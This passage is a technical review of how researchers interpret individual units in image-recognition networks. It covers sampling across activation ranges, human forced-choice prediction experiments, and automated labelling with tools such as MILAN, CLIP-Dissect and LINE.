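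If the artificial units had responded differently from the originals, the team's account of how the originals work would have been wrong or incomplete. Shah notes that the artificial units do not handle varied colours and textures as well as the originals do, so the account is incomplete in that respect. A working copy shows that the method is enough to detect curves, but it does not rule out that the original units do other things too. Olah and colleagues conclude that other stimuli might activate the units, but only rarely or weakly.

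### Sampling by activation level

Sampling by level takes a few images from each part of the activation range, whereas a top-k grid might need thousands of images to reach the middle. The samples show whether the content fades gradually, as it did for the curve detector, or changes to something else. They can also include near misses, which show what changes to the preferred content reduce the response. If the researcher also records how often each level occurs, the samples show how typical the top images are. For the invented unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts, a sample from the upper range would contain both, even though the top nine images are all cats.

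Gorton divides the range from zero to a feature's maximum activation into ten equal intervals and picks images at random from each, citing Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that the top-activating sentences for BERT can be misleading. The intervals contain different numbers of images because most positive activations are weak, and the highest interval may contain only a handful.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) instead takes random images from the top 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent. Even for the most readable units in two layers, the method's descriptions fitted the top 0.1 per cent well, but many images in the two wider samples showed quite different things. The units may still have only one preference, because each class makes up just 50 images, or 0.1 per cent, of ImageNet's validation set. If a unit responds to one class, the other 450 images in its top 1 per cent must show something else, however weakly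 they activate it. The images therefore need to be shown with their activation values, so that a viewer can tell a strong second preference from images that activate the unit only weakly.

### Explaining several ranges at once

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* automates this kind of reading. Its method divides a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges and gives each range a label of up to three concepts, chosen by overlap as in Network Dissection. In a ResNet-18, unit 455 responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Unit 368 had unrelated labels in different ranges: windmill, closet and amusement park.

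The weakest range seldom had a meaningful label. In 93 per cent of 128 units, its label was a default such as "black or blue or grey", which the method also assigns to untrained networks. The second-weakest range had a default label in 37 per cent of units, and the upper three ranges in at most 1 per cent. In the middle ranges, units often responded to general things such as buildings or sky, and the active areas tended to surround the object that produced the highest activations. Some weak activations may therefore come from positions at the edge of the preferred object.

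When the researchers read the labels for all five ranges, they judged about 85 per cent of the units polysemantic, compared with 31 per cent in an earlier study that used only the highest activations. They call this judgement subjective, and one unrelated label among the five is enough to make a unit count as polysemantic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) concludes that the quality of the labels gives no reason to ignore the lower ranges. However, the lowest range has the highest overlap scores largely because its default labels cover much of every picture.

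Oikarinen and Weng use a single formula for the whole range instead. They describe a unit by up to ten concepts, each with a weight, and predict its activation for an image $x$ as

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i\,P(c_i\mid x),$$

where $P(c_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the image shows concept $c_i$. The formula for unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. This unit responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, which methods based on the top images missed. Oikarinen and Weng interpret these as two distinct roles. But ImageNet's labels usually name only the main object, so a husky in the snow counts as a dog, and some of the apparent preference for dogs could be a response to snow.

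They tested the formulas on 10,000 images that they had not used to fit the weights. For units in the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.38, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.12 for Network Dissection. The comparison somewhat favours their method, since the other two give only one concept per unit and aim to describe only high activations. Even a correlation of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Replacing a unit's activations with the predictions recovered only about 7 per cent of the performance lost by using the unit's average for every image.

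Researchers can also generate images that activate a unit within a chosen range. Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020), in *Sampling the “Inverse Set” of a Neuron*, did this for the volcano output unit of a network like AlexNet. The images showed volcanoes at both low and high activations, with more lava and smoke at high ones. A separate network made the images look realistic, so they show what could produce each activation level but not what usually does.

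### The bottom of the ranking

The images that activate a unit least can also be informative if they are ranked by values from before the ReLU. After the ReLU, unit 3b:379 is zero in 89 per cent of cases, and these cannot be ranked meaningfully. Before the ReLU, its lowest values came from curves with the wrong orientation, not from blank or random pictures. This agrees with the negative weights and helps explain how the unit distinguishes between orientations. Because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, suppression affects later layers only by cancelling out excitation within the unit. Least-activating images can also help people predict a unit's response, which the next section covers.

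Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used both ends of the ranking in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*. They studied models that predict the responses of individual macaque neurons, 438 in the early visual area V1 and 205 in the later area V4. They ran 1.2 million ImageNet images through the models and kept the 15 most and 15 least activating images for each neuron. The bottom images were about as coherent as the top ones, but the researchers used them only for neurons with enough baseline activity to suppress. A language model summarised captions of each set, and an image generator made new pictures from the summaries. After the researchers adjusted position, size and rotation, the best picture for 96.1 per cent of V4 neurons produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile for natural images. Random images adjusted in the same way did so for 8.8 per cent. For suppression, the predicted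 response fell below the 5th percentile in 97.6 per cent of eligible V4 neurons but only 56.6 per cent of eligible V1 neurons, perhaps because words describe fine differences in orientation and spacing poorly. All these responses are predictions, as the researchers did not show the generated pictures to live monkeys.

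## Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it will respond to a new picture. Between 2020 and 2023, overlapping groups of researchers in Tübingen ran three experiments testing how well people can do this after looking at a unit's top images. People did very well when the new pictures came from the extremes of the unit's response range. They did much worse when the pictures were less extreme, or when the task was to work out which part of a picture mattered.

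### Choosing between two photographs

The first experiment, in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), used 45 units of InceptionV1. For each unit, participants saw two sets of reference images. Nine images that activate the unit strongly were on the right of the screen, and nine that activate it least were on the left. Two new photographs, the query images, appeared in the middle, and participants had to choose the one that also activates the unit strongly. This is a two-alternative forced choice, so guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

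In some trials the references were real photographs from ImageNet's validation set, and in others they were synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues. A third kind of trial had no references. The queries were always real photographs.

The team ranked the 50,000 photographs by the mean of the unit's activation map before the ReLU, so the lowest-ranked ones suppress the unit most. All real references and queries came from the 110 highest-ranked and 110 lowest-ranked photographs. The team chose such extreme queries to estimate the best performance that the references could support.

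Ten people familiar with convolutional networks took part. They chose correctly in 92 per cent of trials when the reference images were real photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic. Without references, they were close to chance. They also felt more confident with the photographs, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds sooner. The team had meant the photographs only as a baseline for judging the synthetic images.

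Accuracy in a forced choice looks higher than the knowledge behind it, because many guesses are right. Suppose participants recognise the answer in a share $k$ of trials and otherwise succeed at a baseline rate $g$. Their accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)g$, so

$$k=\frac{a-g}{1-g}.$$

With a baseline of 0.5, an accuracy of 92 per cent is what participants would score if they recognised the answer in 84 per cent of trials and guessed in the rest. An accuracy of 82 per cent corresponds to recognising it in 64 per cent. Real trials don't divide so neatly into recognition and guessing, but the formula makes it easier to compare tasks with different baselines.

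### More references, more people and other units

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 units, varied the number of reference images. The same research group later repeated the basic comparison online with 260 crowd workers, half of whom saw real reference images and half synthetic ones. The ranges in the table are plus or minus two standard errors.

| Experiment | References in each trial | Accuracy with real images | Accuracy with synthetic images |
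|---|---|---|---|
| First, in the laboratory | 9 most and 9 least activating | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 9 most and 9 least activating | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% |
| Second, in the laboratory | 1 most activating | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% |
| Online repetition | 9 most and 9 least activating | 84 ± 3% | 65 ± 3% |

Accuracy was higher with real images in every row. A single top image helps, but nine most-activating and nine least-activating images help much more, and the gain is larger for real images (18 points) than for synthetic ones (8 points). When the second experiment tested the two changes separately, showing nine images instead of one tended to raise accuracy, and so did adding the least-activating images. Most published grids leave out the least-activating images, although several participants said they were important for their decisions.

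Thirteen of the 23 participants were lay people, and the experimenter told them only that a computer program had favourite images. They did about as well as the ten experts. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference with so few people, but reading such grids evidently doesn't require much training.

Researchers had picked nine of the 45 units in the first experiment because they seemed easy to interpret. Participants did slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen units, but the difference was statistically significant only when Borowski and colleagues combined the results for real and synthetic references (p = 0.035). Units that authors choose to show in their papers may therefore be slightly easier to interpret than typical ones.

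Difficulty varied more from unit to unit. The easy units seemed to respond to clear shapes or parts of objects, while the reference images for difficult ones were often diverse. For one unit, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with real references, but nine did with synthetic ones. For another, more participants chose correctly with real references. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it. People may be able to match pictures without naming what the pictures share, so this task measures something different from the naming task that Zhou and colleagues gave to crowd workers.

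### Real photographs as a guide to real photographs

One objection is that the real references had an unfair advantage because the queries were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural images are the right test because explanations of a network are mainly meant to account for how it behaves on them. They also point out that supporters of synthetic images claim that these show more precisely what a unit responds to, because they are not limited to what a camera can record. If that were so, synthetic images should also help people predict responses to photographs.

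The reply justifies the choice of queries but does not explain why the real reference images helped more than the synthetic ones. The synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as the best photographs, so they may have shown exaggerated versions of the features. The team tried stopping the synthesis once the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything.

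Correlated content may also have helped people choose correctly for the wrong reason. If a unit responds to feathers and its real references show birds among leaves, the strongly activating query will probably show a bird among leaves too. A participant who believes the unit responds to leaves will still choose it. A high score therefore shows that people can recognise more images like the references, but not that they have found the feature that activates the unit.

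### Covering the part that matters

The second experiment of the three tested this directly. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, argued that someone who knows what causes a unit's response should be able to predict what happens when part of the image disappears. They made the queries as follows:

1. Take one of the 20 images that activate the unit most.
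2. Cover part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, filled with the average colour of the pixels underneath. The square hides about 16 per cent of the picture.
3. Try the square in every position and record the unit's activation each time.
4. Keep two copies: the one with the highest activation and the one with the lowest.

Participants saw the original image, the two copies and nine references, and had to choose the copy that activates the unit more strongly. Since both copies come from one photograph, recognising the general type of picture is no longer enough to choose correctly. For the feather unit, a participant has to decide whether hiding the bird or the leaves lowers the activation more.

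The analysis covers 18 units of InceptionV1 and five groups of 50 crowd workers. Each group saw a different kind of reference.

| References | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic images | 67–68% |
| Real photographs | 66–67% |
| Five real and four synthetic images | 66–67% |
| Real photographs, blurred except for the most important square | 66–67% |

All four kinds of reference helped a little, and none was clearly better than the others. Real images lost the advantage they had in the first experiment, and synthetic images did not isolate the cause as their supporters had hoped. With a baseline of 60 per cent, an accuracy of 67 per cent gives a $k$ of about 0.18, compared with 0.84 for real references in the 2020 experiment.

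The last row is perhaps the most surprising. Participants saw reference photographs in which everything was blurred except the part that mattered most, yet they did no better than with ordinary photographs. This suggests that knowing where to look, which Zeiler and Fergus's projections were also meant to show, may not help much in predicting the effect of a change. However, an unblurred square of 90 pixels is a much coarser hint than a projection.

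### How far simple rules get

Accuracy without references was 60 per cent rather than 50, because people can often guess which part of a photograph matters to a classifier. To see how far such guesses go, Zimmermann and colleagues tested four rules that ignore the unit altogether:

| Rule | Choose the copy in which... | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Main object | the square hides less of the most prominent object | 63% |
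| Variance | the pixels under the square vary less | 63% |
| Centre | the square lies further from the centre | Lower |
| Saliency | the square hides a part that people are less likely to look at | Lower |

The best rules came within about four percentage points of the participants who had references. Three of the researchers had judged by eye which copy hid more of the main object, and the 63 per cent is the average of their individual scores. Their majority vote was right about 70 per cent of the time, more often than the participants in any group. A vote of three has an advantage over individual participants, but the references still added little to a sensible guess about the main object.

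Two of the researchers did all the trials themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the crowd workers, so the low scores probably weren't due to lack of effort. The squares also didn't make the photographs too unusual for the network, as its top predictions about their content hardly changed.

The task accounts for some of the difficulty. In some photographs, the two squares had nearly the same effect on the unit, and accuracy tended to be higher where the effects differed more. The squares could overlap, and a single square could hide both a bird's feathers and its beak. Results also varied a good deal between the 18 units. Participants did very well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were near chance on many others, and were clearly below chance on one. The experiment therefore shows that top images are a weak guide to what makes units like these respond,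 but it doesn't establish exactly how weak they would be in a finer test.

Better synthetic images may help somewhat more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar occlusion task with 174 participants, which compared the method of Olah and colleagues with a newer one called MACO. Participants who saw MACO's images were significantly more likely to choose the right copy. But that experiment used output units, so its result may not apply to hidden ones.

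### Nine networks and 767 units

In the third experiment, described in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to the task of choosing between two different photographs and used it to compare networks. InceptionV1, which they call GoogLeNet, was almost a decade old. Larger networks might be easier to read, because they have more units and so less need to store several features in each. Networks trained on more images also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features people recognise.

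The nine networks differed in several ways:

| What varied | Networks |
|---|---|
| Size | From GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 |
| Basic design | ConvNeXt-B, which is convolutional, and ViT-B, a vision transformer |
| Amount of training data | ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on about a million images, and CLIP versions of both trained on 400 million |
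| Robustness | ResNet-50, and a version trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to its input |

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. A unit's interpretability score is the share of their answers that were correct. The study covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 crowd workers. The analysis uses the 76,000 that passed the quality checks.

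With real references, people chose correctly about 80 per cent of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks scored higher than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B scored somewhat lower. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60 to 85 per cent, did not predict how readable its units were with real references. The team planned the study to detect differences of ten percentage points between networks, so it doesn't rule out a small benefit from scale.

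Synthetic reference images were again less helpful than photographs in all seven networks for which the team made them, though they helped more for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one. The team made none for the two transformers because there was no accepted method for doing so.

Scores varied much more between units within a network than between the averages of different networks. Zimmermann and colleagues expected units to be easier to predict if their activation was concentrated in one part of the image, or if they were active for only a few images, but neither property was closely related to the score. In most networks, a unit's layer did not predict its score either. The two CLIP networks were exceptions, with units in later layers being easier to predict.

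### Taking less extreme photographs

The score of 80 per cent applies only to photographs from the two ends of a unit's range. Later in the study, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder, using units from ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the same references but took the queries from less extreme percentiles. At the 99th percentile, for example, the strongly activating query still activates the unit more strongly than 99 per cent of images do.

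| Level | Where the strong query comes from | Images that activate the unit more, out of 1.28 million | Accuracy with real references | Accuracy with synthetic references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Just below the references | Fewer than 200 | About 80% | Fairly low |
| Medium | 99th percentile | About 13,000 | Drastically lower | Close to 50% |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 | Lower again | Not tested |
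| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 190,000 | Lowest | Not tested |

The paper plots the accuracies for the harder levels without printing the numbers, but describes the drop from easy to medium as "drastic". Synthetic images were almost useless by the medium level. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the units were used at every level, but accuracy fell just as quickly among those 63 alone.

The fall also differed between units. A high score at the easy level did not mean that a unit stayed readable at the harder ones, so the easy task alone may not show which units people understand.

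Part of the decline was to be expected, because the two queries activate the unit at increasingly similar strengths. If a unit's scores followed a bell curve, the queries would be about 7.2 standard deviations apart at the easy level, and 4.7, 3.3 and 2.1 apart at the other three. But 4.7 standard deviations is still a very large difference, so someone who knew what the unit responds to should have little trouble telling such images apart.

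### How people can succeed at the extremes without understanding the unit

In the easy task, people only have to tell the top of the range from the bottom, and they can do that with many different beliefs about a unit. Suppose the feather unit's references show birds among leaves, and three participants have formed different ideas of what the unit responds to. The first query in each pair activates the unit more.

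| Participant's idea | Easy pair: parrot in a tree, or lorry | Harder pair: hat with a feather, or frog on a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Feathers | Right | Right |
| Birds | Right | Has to guess |
| Green leaves | Right | Wrong |

All three answer the easy pair correctly, although only one has understood the unit. The harder pair distinguishes them because things that usually appear together at the top of the ranking appear separately further down.

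People can also be right about the top images and still have no basis for choosing at the harder levels, because the images above the 99th percentile would fill about ten ImageNet classes. Correctly labeling a unit "monarch" doesn't help a participant choose between a moth and a teapot unless they also guess what the unit responds to more weakly. A low score at the harder levels is therefore better evidence that people know little about a unit's whole range than that they have misread its top images.

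The harder task might be unfair if a unit's strongest activations formed a separate peak, because the references could then show one kind of behaviour and the queries another. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen GoogLeNet units. Each unit's activations had a single peak with a smooth tail, so they expected the queries at every level to reflect similar behaviour.

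However, a unit with a smooth tail can still respond to several kinds of image. A plot of the invented cat-and-car unit's activations would also show no gap, but a participant who saw only its top images, all of them cats, would have no reason to choose a car. Some of the errors at the harder levels could come from polysemantic units like this one. The experiment can't show how many, because it recorded which image people chose but not what they thought the unit responded to.

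### Choosing by elimination

People can solve even the easy task without understanding what excites the unit. Participants in the 2020 experiment had already mentioned one shortcut, which was to rule out a query that clearly resembled the least-activating references and choose the other. For example, if those references and one query all show corn, the other query must be the answer, whatever it contains.

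Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this shortcut helps before they designed the clicking and description tasks covered earlier. They repeated the forced choice for two of the nine networks, but replaced the most activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These images carry little or no information about what the unit prefers, so people relying on them alone should have done no better than chance. Participants chose correctly in 60.0 per cent of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer.

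Viewers who answer by elimination still use real information about the unit, such as the fact that the curve detector's lowest values came from curves with the wrong orientation. But the score then no longer measures how well people understand the top images, and its baseline differs between networks.

Colin and colleagues argue that measuring each network from its own baseline can reverse a comparison. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent, 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer scored 80 per cent, 27 points above its baseline. But subtraction understates the gain of the network with the higher baseline, because it has less room to improve. Putting the baselines into the formula for $k$ gives about 0.57 for both networks, so the data hardly support ranking either above the other.

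### Patterns, clicks and graded predictions

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) used a forced-choice task to compare single units with mixtures of units. Their three experiments had 481 participants and covered 80 units from each of ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

For each unit, they took its 300 most activating images and broke down the activations of the whole layer into ten patterns. If the rows of a matrix $A$ hold the layer's activations for each image, the method looks for two smaller matrices with

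$$A\approx ZD^{\mathsf T},$$

where no entry of $Z$ or $D$ is negative. Each column of $D$ is one pattern, a mixture of units, and $Z$ records how strongly each image contains it. The researchers chose the pattern that was most often the strongest among the 300 images, ranked photographs by that pattern, and gave participants the same task as for the unit itself.

People did better with the patterns than with the units in all three experiments, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more readable than VGG-16 only when people judged patterns, probably because its single units mix more features. The 2023 result that newer networks are no easier to read might therefore apply only to their single units.

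The comparison favours the patterns in one respect. If a unit responds to both cats and cars, the procedure might keep only the cat pattern, and participants would then be judging something simpler than the unit. The result shows that the chosen pattern is easier to recognise, but not that people who study it can predict everything the unit does.

The clicking task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* has no second image to rule out, and it led to a similar conclusion about progress. ViT-B scored highest, although it is older than the four general-purpose models in the comparison, and performance on other tasks did not predict readability. Features were easier to locate in models whose activations were concentrated in small areas (a rank correlation of 0.91). Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such link for single convolutional units. The 2026 correlation is based on the averages of only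 six models, so it doesn't show that concentrated activation makes an individual feature easier to read.

Chiaburu and colleagues asked people to predict the strength of a response instead of choosing between two images. The 21 initial participants first looked at five top images for a sparse autoencoder feature, with the activation printed on each patch, and worked out what the feature responds to. They then rated 16 patches in each of ten images as low, medium or high. Half of the images were random, so the task also covered ordinary responses, which a choice between extremes leaves out. Participants needed 25 minutes on average for just two features, one for bare branches and one for water. In the 2023 study, crowd workers judged 40 units each, and Zimmermann and colleagues based their pay on about 11 minutes of work. Even with this quicker task, testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000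 units would have cost about $25,000, which is one reason researchers have since looked for ways to automate the task.

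## When a model reads the grid

Since 2022, researchers have used other models to do much of the viewer's work. Some label units. Others take the forced-choice test that Zimmermann and colleagues gave to people, or judge whether a grid shows one thing or several. Models can misread a grid just as people can, so researchers have also automated tests of the labels on new images.

### Captioning the top regions

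The most direct substitute for a human viewer is a program that captions the grid. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called MILAN. It takes the 15 images that most activate a unit and masks everything except the regions where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile. Its training data covered about 20,000 units from seven networks. For each unit, three Mechanical Turk workers looked at these regions and described what the regions had in common.

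They trained two models on these 60,000 descriptions. A captioning model estimates $p(d\mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set of regions $E$ with the words $d$. A language model estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would use those words for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

$$\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d).$$

The second term lowers the score of stock phrases. With $\lambda=1$ it also discourages words such as "the" and produces clumsy text, so Hernandez and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.2, which weakens the preference for specific descriptions. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.2 and "splashes of water" 0.05, and people use these phrases for 10 and 0.1 per cent of all units, respectively. "Splashes of water" scores higher with $\lambda=1$ (3.9 against 0.7), but "animals" scores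 higher with $\lambda=0.2$ (−1.1 against −1.6). This may be one reason why *CLIP-Dissect* describes MILAN's labels as often too generic.

On networks it had not trained on, MILAN produced descriptions closer to people's than Network Dissection did. BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts, was 0.31 to 0.38 for MILAN and 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. But the people had seen the same 15 images, so the scores test how well MILAN can replace a human viewer and don't show whether that viewer is right about the unit. Some of MILAN's mistakes resemble those of a hasty viewer. Its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes, and it labeled another unit "athletes" when the highlighted regions showed a crowd.

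Hernandez and colleagues also tested whether the labels are useful. They trained a ResNet-18 on ten classes and wrote the class name in the corner of half the training pictures. The network was 58.8 per cent accurate on test pictures with a random class name in the corner. MILAN's labels mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while removing units without regard to their labels raised it by less than one point. The gain was 3.1 points when they chose how many units to remove without using the pictures with random names. So labels based on 15 images can provide some information about what units do in the network.

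### Matching activations to a list of words

MILAN depends on its collection of human descriptions, which limits its use on other tasks, as Kopf, Bommer and colleagues point out in *CoSy* (2024). CLIP-Dissect needs no such collection, because it uses CLIP to compare pictures with words:

1. For every image in the probe dataset and every word on a list, calculate how well CLIP thinks they match.
2. Record the unit's mean activation for every image.
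3. Choose the word whose matches best fit the unit's activations.

The standard list is the 20,000 most common English words, and a researcher can replace it without labelling any images.

The third step uses only the top 100 images. Let $p(t\mid x_i)$ be the probability that CLIP gives the word $t$ for the image in place $i$, and let $w_i$ be a weight that falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the hundredth. The score is

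$$\sum_{i=1}^{100}\log\big(1-w_i+w_i\,p(t\mid x_i)\big)-\log p(t),$$

where $p(t)$ is lower for words that fit few of the layer's units. An image that doesn't fit the word at all contributes about −6.2 in first place and −3.5 in hundredth place, so a single misfit cannot rule out a word.

Oikarinen and Weng, who developed the method, tested it on the output units of a ResNet-50, whose correct names are known. Given the 1,000 class names to choose from, it named 95.0 per cent of the units correctly. When they compared activations with matches over all images, using cosine similarity, it named 15.9 per cent correctly, probably because the many weakly activating images had too much influence. The most strongly activating images are therefore a good guide to a unit's name, at least for units trained to detect a single class. They also judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and found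 65.5 per cent to be a good match.

The method can also name things that the grid doesn't show. Using images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds, it found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified a unit for the little blue heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which would hardly have made a person think of a heron. However, simple patterns are harder to identify because the method reduces each activation map to one number and so ignores where the unit is active.

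### Proposing a label, testing it and revising it

Both methods produce a label in one pass. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, instead let a language model propose a label, see how well it does and try again. Their loop works as follows:

1. Rank ImageNet's 1,000 class names by how strongly 50 photographs of each class activate the unit. Put the five best names and five random ones on a scoreboard.
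2. Give the scoreboard to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which proposes a new concept of one to three words. It sees names and scores but no images.
3. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, make five pictures of the concept with varied lighting and camera angles.
4. Run the pictures through the network. The unit's average activation is the concept's score.
5. Add the concept to the scoreboard and return to step 2, for ten rounds in all.
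6. Ask the language model to sum up the three best concepts in one phrase, and score that too.

The method also scores the names from step 1 using generated pictures, so that all scores are comparable. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

One example is unit 1255 in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. The highest-scoring names for it were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72), "barbell" (0.62) and "parallel bars" (0.35), followed by unrelated names such as "beer glass" (0.19).

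| Round | Proposed concept | Score | Already on the scoreboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parallel bars | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | Flat surface | 0.11 | No |
| 3 | Weightlifting | 1.46 | No |
| 4 | Bar | 0.10 | No |
| 5 | Weighted axis | 0.16 | No |
| 6 | Iron | 0.23 | No |
| 7 | Heavy bar | 0.18 | No |
| 8 | Dumbbell | 0.72 | Yes |
| 9 | Barbell | 0.62 | Yes |
| 10 | Weight bar | 0.64 | No |
| Summary | Table-based exercise | 0.66 | No |

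In the second round, the language model guessed that the pool table and the gym equipment have a flat surface in common, but the low score counted against this. In the third round, it tried a concept based on what the gym weights are used for, which scored far higher than anything on the original list. None of its later proposals scored higher, and three of its ten proposals were repeats.

The label "weightlifting" doesn't explain the second-highest score. The unit may respond to rooms where people exercise or play, or it may respond separately to pool tables. After the third round, the language model proposed only variations on weights, so the loop never tested either idea. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to follow the highest score and neglect other things a unit responds to. A low score can also come from the image generator, since it is unclear what a picture of a "weighted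 axis" should look like.

### Letting a similarity model take the forced-choice test

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the forced-choice test instead of the label. Their Machine Interpretability Score uses an image-similarity model in place of the participant. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the most and least activating reference images, and let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a query image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. The model first calculates how much more each query resembles the strongly activating references:

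$$\Delta(q)=s(q,E^+)-s(q,E^-).$$

If $q^+$ is the query that activates the unit strongly and $q^-$ the other, the probability of a correct choice is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+)-\Delta(q^-)]\big)},$$

where $\alpha$ determines how decisively the model chooses. A unit's score is the average of $P$ over many pairs of queries, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing. For instance, if $\alpha$ is 10 and the two queries have values of 0.2 and −0.1, then $P$ is about 0.95.

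The score correlated well with the human results from the 2023 experiment. It also predicted which units new participants would find easy or difficult. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could then score more than 70 million units in 835 models, far more than people could judge. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less readable units, and a model's units also tended to become less readable as its accuracy rose during training. The human experiment had shown no link between accuracy and readability, but it covered far fewer models.

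The similarity model is given the easy test, so it can succeed without identifying what the unit responds to, like the participants who mistook the feather unit for a leaf unit. Its score can't reveal such a mistake because the model doesn't produce a description of what the unit responds to.

Zhou and Klindt also applied the score to neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques, 58 in one animal and 110 in the other, using responses to 3,200 images. They expected neurons with high scores to have closer counterparts in the other animal. The correlations were positive but weak (0.16 and 0.14), and neither was statistically significant.

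### Asking whether a grid shows one feature

Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the more open task of judging whether a unit's top 20 images showed a single feature. The prompt allowed the feature to be a texture or pattern with no obvious name. At each network size, GPT-5.4 judged five groups of 100 units that had a close match in another network and five groups of 100 that did not.

The networks ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. In OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and image generators, matched units were easier to read in larger networks, while unmatched units were harder to read. Matched units also make up a smaller share of larger networks, so a typical unit probably becomes harder to read as networks grow.

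Dravid and colleagues tried grids of 2 to 50 images, and the model judged a smaller share of units to have a single feature as the grids grew. One possible explanation is that units have other preferences that appear just below their top images, like the invented unit that responds to cats and cars. But larger grids could also spoil more correct readings, because they are more likely to include an odd image and the feature has to explain every image. The difference between matched and unmatched units stayed about the same at every grid size, so that comparison is more trustworthy than the percentages.

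To check GPT-5.4's readings, Dravid and colleagues gave it ten new images per unit: the next five in the ranking and five random ones from the bottom half. It classified 79.2 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It missed about 30 per cent of the activating images, and about 14 per cent of the images it picked as activating were not. The two groups again come from far apart in the ranking, so the result is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.4 could predict ordinary responses.

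What counts as one feature also depends on the level of description. Dravid and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs. The unit has one preference if the animals are classed as mammals and two if they are classed by species.

### Testing a label on retrieved images

A label that fits the images it came from may still fail on others. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, tested this for a layer of 64 units in a network that recognises ten kinds of scene. They used concept induction, which searches for a logical description that covers one set of examples and excludes another. For each unit, the first set was the images that produced at least 80 per cent of its maximum activation, and the second was those that produced at most 20 per cent. The program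 searched about 2 million classes from Wikipedia's category system, using the names of the objects in each image.

Dalal and colleagues then typed each label into Google Images, collected up to 200 pictures and ran most of them through the network. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80 per cent of its pictures activated the unit. Here are six of their results:

| Label | Fit on the original images | Pictures of the label that activated the unit | Other pictures that did | Confirmed? |
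|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% | Yes |
| Central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% | Yes |
| Building | 0.997 | 89.0% | 72.3% | Yes |
| Casserole | 0.999 | 45.2% | 36.4% | No |
| Dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16.0% | 39.1% | No |
| Plank and casserole | 0.998 | 3.8% | 3.9% | No |

The failures did not show in the fit on the original images, where 1 is perfect. With 2 million classes to choose from and only 1,370 images to explain, a program can nearly always find a class that separates the two sets. Only 20 of the 64 units got a confirmed label. Some of the other 44 may never have been active, but six labels failed among the 20 units that Dalal and colleagues present as representative. A few labels may have failed because of the search terms, as it's unclear what Google should return for "plank and casserole".

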